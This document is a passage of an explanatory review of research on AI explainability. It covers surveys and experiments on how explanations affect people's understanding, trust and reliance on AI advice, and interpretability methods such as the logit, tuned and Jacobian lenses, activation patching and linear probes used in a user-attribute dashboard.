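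Next, 112 people had to use a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Their average answer was 0.36 points from the middle, towards accuracy. High stakes moved it another 0.42 points in that direction, and scarcity moved it 0.30 points. People were therefore most willing to give up explanations in the situations where they had valued them most. In a larger study, 1,344 people each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. Their average answer was 0.32 points towards accuracy, but the effects of stakes and scarcity were very small.

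These results are consistent with each other. If a wrong decision could kill someone, accuracy and explanations both become more valuable, but the value of accuracy may increase more. The overall preference was also mild. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in both studies, so many individual answers must have favored explanations.

Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have favoured it. The extremes of the slider probably did too, since hardly anyone would want an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well it explains itself.

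The Ada Lovelace Institute got nearly the opposite result. Its researchers told people that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that "it may not always be possible to explain" their decisions. Only 8% of respondents thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, while 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision. But the 62% appears to include the 37% of respondents who wanted humans to make the decisions, an option that the slider did not offer. That would leave about a quarter who were content for AI to decide if it always explained its decisions. The option of an explanation "even if it reduces accuracy" also didn't specify how many more mistakes this would mean.

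Even people who have time to think about whether accuracy or explanations matter more give different answers for different uses of AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The juries preferred accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in two scenarios outside healthcare.

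### Reasons for wanting an explanation

One possible reason for the difference is that people can do more with an explanation in some situations than in others. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, a collaboration between Google and the market research firm Ipsos, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants discussed AI that diagnoses strokes, screens job applicants, scores people's credit or recognises faces for the police. In each case they could choose a system that was right 75%, 85% or 95% of the time, but the more accurate systems offered less transparency. For the police system, transparency meant outside oversight and a chance to appeal instead of an explanation.

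Participants mostly wanted explanations so they could act on them. An explanation could reveal an error, such as incorrect data behind a low credit score, or help them challenge the result. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others wanted to know how to do better next time. A rejected applicant could work on the missing qualifications, and someone with poor credit could change how they handled money "so the computer will smile upon me", as one participant put it.

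Some people gave reasons that went beyond the individual case. Explanations might expose discrimination in hiring, or teach doctors something about strokes that a diagnosis alone would not. A few people saw an explanation as a sign of respect, and some said they were just the kind of person who needs to know.

The 95% accurate system worried people who imagined being among the other 5%. One compared it to poker, where even the best hand can lose. A German participant pointed out that if every employer used the same system, someone could send a thousand applications and get the same rejection each time. Today, different employers might at least apply different criteria.

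Participants also gave reasons for doing without explanations. For a stroke, speed and accuracy mattered more than an explanation, and a Finnish participant saw little consolation in "a good explanation if you're already in a casket". Participants might not understand an explanation, or might already know the reason for a decision, as with a fine for running a red light. Some didn't need to know how a system worked if it had proved reliable, or wouldn't have asked a human for an explanation in the same situation.

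Woodruff and colleagues report that the severity of consequences was often not the main consideration. A stroke and a wrongful arrest can both ruin a life, but a stroke patient can do almost nothing with an explanation, while an innocent suspect could use one to contest the accusation. This may be why the citizens' juries treated healthcare differently. It also suggests that Nussberger and colleagues' finding about high stakes may not apply to every serious decision.

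If people want an explanation for a purpose, something else may serve that purpose better. One American didn't expect to understand a credit score however well someone explained it, and chose the most accurate system provided they could still appeal. Others wanted room to negotiate if, for example, a child's accident had left them with large medical bills, and even a perfect explanation of the score wouldn't give them that.

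Appeals are the least important of these purposes for a chatbot's advice, because the user can ignore the advice, but the other purposes still apply. If a chatbot advised someone to stay in their job, an explanation might show them that the model had misread the size of their savings, or how much they would need to save before it recommended quitting. They might not need to see the model's internals to learn either.

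### What people ask of AI companies

Pollsters usually supply the possible answers, so open-ended questions are useful for learning what people bring up by themselves. In April 2026, the polling company YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 US adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The participants had volunteered and were not a representative sample of the population.

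The most common subject was AI's usefulness in everyday life, which 63% mentioned. The accuracy and bias of AI's information came second. About a third discussed whether companies were responsible and trustworthy, and 21% talked about privacy and data.

One man wanted "transparency settings so I can see why an AI gave a certain answer". He also wanted to delete his data easily, limit what the AI remembers about him, and choose when it should act and when it should only suggest. Another thought companies should clearly explain "how AI works, what data it uses, and how decisions are made". This is a request for facts about the system, whereas the first man wanted individual answers explained. A company could give him sources, a confidence score or a readout of the model's internals, but it isn't clear from his published response which he would prefer.

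### Why stated wishes are weak evidence

According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, survey results depend heavily on how the questions are framed, who is sampled and when. The disagreement over accuracy is an example. Questions about transparency also rarely include a trade-off, so a person who says they want an explanation might not wait ten seconds for it or pay another dollar a month.

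Some people may also misunderstand the question. When Nussberger and colleagues varied stakes and scarcity separately, they defined "explainable" and then checked whether participants understood the definition and the task. They excluded 36 of the 120 people for failing the check twice, but a poll without such a check would have counted those people's answers.

Judging something you have never used is even harder. In a Consumer Reports survey, only 1% of respondents said they had used an AI agent in financial services, and most of those who described the agent described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection. Yet all respondents answered the question about what would make them comfortable with such agents.

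Displays of a model's internals are probably even less familiar, since most of the interfaces Huang and colleagues found are for expert auditors. People who say they would like to see inside a model have to imagine the display, and may picture something much clearer than a row of scores. People who have used such a display can at least rate what they saw, but a high rating doesn't show that the display helped them.

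Experience with automated decisions may make people view them more or less favorably. Only 20% of respondents to the Consumer Reports survey said they would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages. Among respondents who said they had been through an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% felt negative. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions were different and people whose applications succeeded had a reason to be pleased.

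Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes because few people had yet faced a real choice between more and less interpretable systems. They suggest that researchers could later observe patients choosing between an uninterpretable algorithm that far outperforms doctors and an interpretable one that only slightly outperforms them.

A chatbot company could run a simpler test by putting an explanation behind a button and counting how many people still press it after a month. A low count wouldn't prove that people don't care about the button, since they may like knowing it is there.

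## Controlled experiments on what explanations do to understanding, trust and reliance

Surveys record what people hope explanations will do for them, while controlled experiments measure the effects by giving an explanation to some people but not others and comparing the groups. Most of these experiments used simple systems, such as a formula that prices apartments, a program that labels photographs, or a simulated AI whose mistakes the researchers chose in advance.

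Participants in these experiments usually had to accept or reject a single recommendation, so the results are mainly about how people read explanations and may not carry over to chatbots. Pyae (2026) points out in *Verification Without Distrust* that chatbot users can rephrase a question, ask for another answer or look up the facts elsewhere. The experimental tasks also had correct answers, which a question to a chatbot about quitting a job may not have.

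### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Nearly all its predictions were the same in every version, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented it.

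In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions most accurately, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who had a model but saw no formula.

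Participants could see the formula while they guessed, so a good guess may only mean that they could do the arithmetic. Nobody could work through the arithmetic of a language model with billions of weights.

The two-feature formula didn't help people make better use of the predictions. Participants would have done better to adopt the model's prices, which were more accurate than their own. But people who saw the formula strayed from those prices about as far as people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. They said they were more confident in the predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

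The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who had not seen it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

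Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they encountered the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a message saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared, which suggests that people could recognise the problem once something directed their attention to it.

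Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the output to be different. These are contrastive, as Miller recommends. In the experiment, 236 people estimated house prices in the Netherlands with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and another got a score for the importance of each feature. A third group saw one set of changes to the house that would lower the AI's price estimate by 50,000, and a fourth saw ranges of such changes, which the researchers call interval explanations.

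For the first twenty houses, participants saw the AI's price and any explanation before they gave their own estimate. The interval group came closer to the true prices than the group without explanations, while the other two kinds of explanation made no significant difference. For the next twenty houses, participants guessed the AI's price, and no group did significantly better than the others.

Röber and colleagues interpret the first result as better understanding of the model, but people could also have come closer to the true price by copying the AI more often, without knowing how it reached its price. The explanations did not measurably help in the second task, which tested understanding more directly. Participants in that task had to rely on what they had learned from earlier explanations, unlike the people with the two-feature formula. A chatbot user who wants to anticipate the next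 answer has to do much the same.

### How people interpret an explanation

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical account of what people infer from an explanation. In this account, people first assume that an AI will judge as they would, much as Bonezzi and colleagues think people do with judges and recruiters. People then compare the AI's explanation with the one they would have given, and revise their assumption if the two differ.

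The theory covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an AI's label for it. Suppose someone sees a photograph of a toaster with a quill pen beside it and has to guess which of the two labels the AI chose. Yang and colleagues calculate the guess with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

belief in a label after seeing the map ∝ belief before seeing it × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

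The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for the two labels still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's map matches the one a person would draw to justify the label. The number λ determines how much a mismatch counts against a label.

For example, suppose the person is 70% sure the AI chose "toaster" and 30% sure it chose "quill", but the map mostly highlights the quill. The map's similarity is 0.2 to a map for "toaster" and 0.8 to a map for "quill". If λ is 3, the result is 0.7 × exp(−2.4), or about 0.06, for "toaster" and 0.3 × exp(−0.6), or about 0.16, for "quill". After the two results are scaled to add up to 1, the person is 72% sure the AI chose "quill".

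The researchers tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which a real image classifier had mislabelled. They asked 41 people to guess the classifier's labels without maps and 46 to guess with them. Other participants created the human maps for the comparison by marking the regions they considered important for each label.

Without maps, people guessed 73% of the time that the AI had chosen the correct label, which is consistent with expecting it to see what they saw. With maps, their guesses were 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The theory's predictions for individual photographs matched people's guesses closely, with a correlation of 0.86. Part of this match is unsurprising because the theory's starting beliefs came directly from the group without maps, but those beliefs alone fitted the guesses significantly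 worse.

The benefit depended on how often the AI was wrong. Here it was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, so people made many false assumptions that the maps could correct. If it had been right nine times out of ten and the effects had stayed the same size, the maps would have made people's guesses slightly worse on average.

If the theory also holds for text, an explanation will be most informative when it differs from what the reader expected. Someone who asks a chatbot about quitting a job and sees "young child" highlighted will learn little if they would have given the child the same weight. They would learn more from seeing that the nervous wording of their question had affected the answer.

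### Trust and expectations

Whether an explanation increases trust also depends on what people expected. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) describes an experiment on peer grading, in which students grade each other's work and an algorithm adjusts the grades. The experiment involved 103 students on the online course platform Coursera, according to the marketing research company WARC. Kizilcec compared three levels of transparency, according to the research digest The Living Library. At the middle level, students read a paragraph about how the grading worked. At the highest level, they also saw the raw grades from their peers and how the algorithm had adjusted each one.

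Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received the paragraph. Adding the raw grades eliminated this gain in trust. Among students whose grade met their expectations, trust did not vary with how much information they received.

This experiment was small, though people often cite it as evidence that too much transparency destroys trust. Each of the three levels had about 34 students, and only some of them were disappointed. The raw grades may also have given students good reason to lose trust, for example by showing that one classmate had graded them far lower than the others did.

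Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found a different pattern. They built a meter that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up the weights of any words that appear on a list of 600. Some people saw only the meter, while others also saw each of these words highlighted in a colour that showed how positive or negative the system rated it.

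After trying the meter with 12 students, Springer and Whittaker asked 41 people online to write about an emotional experience. Participants rated the tone of their own writing, the tone the meter had shown, and the meter's accuracy. Those who saw only the meter judged its accuracy almost entirely by whether it agreed with them, with a correlation of −0.90 between disagreement and perceived accuracy. Among those who also saw highlighting, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant.

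The regression implies that highlighting lowered perceived accuracy by 1.4 points among people who agreed exactly with the meter and raised it among those who disagreed by more than about 1.3 points. With highlighting, people who had been satisfied with the meter saw its individual mistakes. One had written "I was not thrilled" and noticed that the system treated "thrilled" as very positive. People whose writing the meter had misjudged could see what it was doing, and some gave it credit for getting most words right.

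The meter was crude. In the researchers' tests, the underlying model's ratings were off by an average of 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the participants who lost confidence in the meter had learned something true about it. It is less clear that the others had reason to feel reassured, since the meter had misrated their writing. Showing users a language model's internals could have similar effects, because it too may reveal odd details behind an answer that seemed fine.

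### Explanations without content

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to grant a request if it comes with a reason, even one that contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues tested whether such empty explanations also increase trust in software. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but with 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds of explanation.

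Bad explanations can also make people rely on an AI less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers. Some received "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation, and participants generally preferred their own intuition.

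Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, used an AI that classified images. People significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen how it performed. Yang and colleagues' theory could account for this, because such explanations look nothing like the ones people would have given. A faithful explanation may therefore lead people to reject good advice when a model is accurate for reasons that seem strange to them.

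The effect of an explanation may also depend on how much people already know. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people a video of a simulated chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. The diagnosis came with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Trust did not differ significantly between these groups for migraine, and the difference for temporal arteritis was larger but still not quite significant. People who know little about a subject may need an explanation more, but they are also less able to judge whether it is good.

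### Accepting advice whether it is right or wrong

In Pyae's survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they double-checked the answers. Measuring trust therefore can't replace observing how people act on good and bad advice.

Many early experiments on explanations used an AI far more accurate than the participants. In one, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is this much better, people can improve their results just by accepting more of its advice.

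Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided the problem by matching the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people. The 1,626 participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

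For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

This was partly because the explanations' effects cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explanations of the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They therefore increased over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of its mistakes there easy to spot, and so learned to be more careful.

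The researchers also tried to improve the explanations. In one version, the AI highlighted evidence for both answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but their final answers were not significantly better. In another version, one of the researchers picked the highlighted passages by hand. This made no significant difference to accuracy either, but for the beer reviews, 70% of the people who had this version found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence.

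In the last part of the experiment by Röber and colleagues, participants chose whether to use the AI's price or their own for each of thirty houses. The interval group chose the AI's price more often than the group without explanations, but only when they had complete information about the house. This probably helped them on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they used their own price. The researchers did not test whether people chose the AI's price when it was right and their own when it was wrong. The modest benefit in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, also from 2026, came without a measurable improvement in rejecting wrong advice.

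### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, designers could try to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements.

In one experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how each would affect carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the cases, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so its advice was wrong.

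Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. For others, the researchers used one of three forms of cognitive forcing. These participants had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers found no significant differences between the three forms and combined the results. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

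| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than participants who had no AI. Cognitive forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that it also made people follow correct advice less often.

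Buçinca and colleagues report a conflict between what people liked and what helped them. Participants who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. However, average ratings for trust and liking were only slightly lower with cognitive forcing, and the differences were not significant, though participants did find the system more complex.

Cognitive forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work solved the whole task, including choosing the best replacement, 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Among people who enjoy it less, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient to remove.

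The experiment with apartment prices is consistent with this, since people who gave their own estimates first were better at correcting the model later. Someone who wants advice about a job could do this without special software by writing down their own view before asking the chatbot.

### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain, and doubt that over-reliance is just a failure to think. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

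Suppose someone gets 20 points for finding the exit of a maze. An AI suggests an exit and is right 80% of the time, so accepting its suggestion without checking earns 16 points on average. Solving a hard maze without the AI takes effort worth 10 points, which leaves a net gain of 10.

Now the AI also highlights its path, which must cross a wall if the exit is wrong. Looking for such a crossing takes 1 point of effort. One time in five, the person finds a crossing and has to solve the maze after all, which adds an average of 2 points of effort per maze. Checking is therefore worth 20 − 1 − 2 = 17 points, slightly more than accepting the advice. If the AI instead describes its path in words ("left, up, right..."), checking might take 8 points of effort and be worth only 10 points.

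The table adds an easy maze, which takes 2 points of effort to solve, 1 to check with a highlighted path and 2 to check with written directions. It also adds a hard maze with a prize of 100 points.

| | Accept the advice | Solve the maze | Check the highlighted path | Check the written directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, prize 20 | 16 | 18 | 18.6 | 17.6 |
| Hard maze, prize 20 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 10 |
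| Hard maze, prize 100 | 80 | 90 | 97 | 90 |

In the easy maze, the person has no reason to accept the advice blindly even without an explanation, so an explanation can't reduce over-reliance much. In the hard maze, only the highlighted path makes checking worthwhile when the prize is small, but any kind of checking is better than blind acceptance when the prize is large.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found this pattern in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four exits and a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in smaller ones. Written directions did not reduce it in mazes of any size. People over-relied less when the researchers paid them 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. In another study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to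 understand or came with harder mazes.

One version turned the path blue wherever it continued beyond a wall, which made the mistake obvious. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people reject bad advice when they can see at a glance that it is bad.

In these mazes, the explanation always exposed the mistake, but an explanation of a chatbot's advice may not. Someone who reads that a model recommended staying in their job because they have a child can confirm that they have a child, but this doesn't tell them whether staying is wise. It would be easier for them to notice that the model had used a wrong figure for their savings.

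By the same arithmetic, a more accurate AI can remove the reason to check its advice. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, accepting its advice in the hard maze with the small prize would be worth 19 points, and checking the highlighted path would be worth 18.5. A sensible person would then stop checking and miss every remaining mistake, unless the stakes were higher or checking took even less effort.

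## Turning internal activity into words and scores

The researchers who showed people a model's formula for predicting apartment prices could be sure the model used that formula. Nobody can print such a formula for a language model, so anyone who wants to display its internals has to translate some of its activations into something readable and then test whether the translation is faithful. Researchers have turned activations into likely words, the probability that a user belongs to some group, and scores for traits such as flattery.

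### Reading a layer as words

A language model computes its final token scores, or logits, by multiplying the last activation by a table of weights. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, multiplies an earlier layer's activation by the same table. This shows which token would score highest if the computation stopped at that layer.

Suppose a model has two numbers per token, and its table contains the weights (1, 2) for "Paris" and (2, 0) for "Rome". If the activation at layer 10 is (3, 1), "Paris" scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and "Rome" scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, so the logit lens puts "Rome" first. If the activation at layer 20 is (1, 3), "Paris" scores 7 and "Rome" scores 2, so the top-scoring word changes from "Rome" to "Paris" between the two layers.

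Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate the method with two sentences. Their model continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". Their browser tool shows the results in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. In the row for "Tower", at layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, though neither word is in the sentence. The model linked the tower to France without using the words "is in the city of", because they come after "Tower".

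Such a grid is easy to overinterpret. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may have disappeared by layer 30, and information the model needs later may never appear among the top-ranked words. Lincroft and colleagues also found that the lens works best when the next word is a single predictable token. The reply to a question about quitting a job might begin with "That" or "It", and the words that rank high just before the reply starts may reveal little about whether it will advise staying.

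### Copying an activation to see whether it matters

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. Researchers run the model on the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and save its activations. They then run it on the sentence about the Colosseum, and the model produces "Rome". Finally, they run the Colosseum sentence again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with a saved one. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum sentence, the model produced "Paris".

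A patch may also change the scores without changing which word scores highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends comparing the shift with the gap between the two original runs. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 6 in the Eiffel Tower sentence and −4 in the Colosseum sentence. If the patch raises the difference from −4 to 3.5, it has closed 75% of the 10-point gap.

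The direction of copying also matters, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence into the Colosseum sentence tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "Paris". Copying the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower sentence tests whether the original activation was necessary, in which case "Paris" should disappear. If the model has two separate routes to "Paris", neither may be necessary, because each might be sufficient on its own.

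A patch that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that an activation is irrelevant. Besides backup routes, *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions that the copied numbers may not fit their new context, or that the model may spread the information over several activations. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results could also change with how researchers measured the effect and altered the input.

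Even a successful patch does not confirm what the logit lens showed, because it copies the whole activation, including everything the lens left out. The activation at "Tower" clearly affected the answer, but it may have done so by identifying the Eiffel Tower, with later layers then retrieving the city. To test whether "France" or "Paris" mattered, researchers have to change only the part of the activation that corresponds to that word.

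### Lenses fitted to the model

The logit lens assumes that early layers represent information in the same format as the last layer, which is often false. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on one excerpt run through the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. With two other models, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input word.

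The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer. If h is the layer's activation and W is the model's own table of weights, the logit lens computes W × h (usually after some rescaling), while the tuned lens computes W × (A × h + b). Training adjusts A and b on a large amount of text until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

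Belrose and colleagues then checked whether the tuned lens depended on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens, removed each one from the model's activations, and measured how much the model's output changed. In one layer of a small model, a direction's effect on the lens correlated with its effect on the model at 0.89. None of the directions they tested had a strong effect on the lens but little on the model.

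However, a lens trained to match the final answer may show that answer too early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers, so someone looking only at the top word would have missed Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars", but it gave fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the way through.

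Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects the model's output, immediately or later in the text. If raising a number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the last layer by 0.03, the effect is 3. A Jacobian is a table of these effects for every pair of a middle-layer number and a last-layer number. They calculated Jacobians for 1,000 pieces of text and averaged them to get one table, J, for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens computes W × J × h. For the Mars prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

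Each word has its own direction in the Jacobian lens, so researchers can swap two words without changing the rest of the activation. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model produced "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model produced "6". They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps based on the logit lens or the tuned lens worked less often.

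These tests support the lens, but another experiment shows that even a correct readout can mislead, because what it shows may not influence the output. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever they asked the model to do. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked for the language of the passage. It also changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

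The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines at about the right place, yet numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked about the length of a line. The readout for the question about quitting a job can't show for certain whether the child affected the advice, whether or not "child" appears in it.

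The Jacobian lens has other limitations. It displays single tokens, so "photo" could be part of "photoperiodism" or another word, as Barez and colleagues point out. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers sometimes can't make sense of later ones.

Most of the evidence comes from large Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how well the results apply to smaller ones. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to replicate the results on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the method a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but notes that it identifies what the model represents rather than how the model computes it.

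### Linear probes

Lenses rank words from the model's vocabulary, whereas a linear probe measures one property that researchers have chosen in advance, such as whether the user is a child. The probe is a small classifier. Software learns a weight for each number in the activation from labelled examples, and the probe then computes

probability = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, θ is the list of weights, and x · θ means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The function σ turns this sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%.

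*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows what the model has inferred about its user. The team trained probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, which represents each token with 5,120 numbers at each layer.

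The researchers could not find suitable conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 of them, asking, for example, for a conversation with a male user. GPT-4 then classified the users based on the text. Its labels matched the intended ones for 88% of the conversations about age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4 often couldn't determine a user's education, so the researchers report no figure for it. They also dropped a non-binary category because both the conversations and the probes trained on them had many problems.

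Chen and colleagues read an attribute by adding an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to the conversation and applying the probe to the activation at the message's last token. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

Those conversations came from the same language models as the training examples. If GPT-3.5 gave the male users in them stereotypical interests, a probe could do well by detecting the stereotypes and then fail with real men. Researchers also need to check whether a probe could have learned almost any set of labels. Barez and colleagues describe training a second probe on random labels. If it does almost as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the activations represent the property.

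To test whether the attributes affected the model's answers, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes, the control probes, on the last token of the user's own message, without the added sentence. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to its activations in layers 20 to 29 while it wrote a reply. For each attribute they used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, for instance steered once towards "female" and once towards "male". The steering counted as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer was which, and random guessing would be right about half the time.

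| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading every attribute but better at steering. Steering with them succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions, compared with 105 for the reading probes. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the control probes learned from activations the model computed while handling many different requests, whereas the reading probes learned from the artificial task of naming an attribute.

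A probe is trained to separate the examples, whether or not the model uses the same information. Suppose one number in an activation records the user's gender perfectly, but no later layer uses it. Another number records it less reliably, but later layers use it to write the reply. The most accurate probe would put all its weight on the first number, and changing that number would not affect the reply. A probe based on the second number would make more mistakes but would be better for steering the model.

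Steering can expose effects that a readout doesn't. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the chatbot's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who saw only "lower" on a dashboard would have had no reason to expect this.

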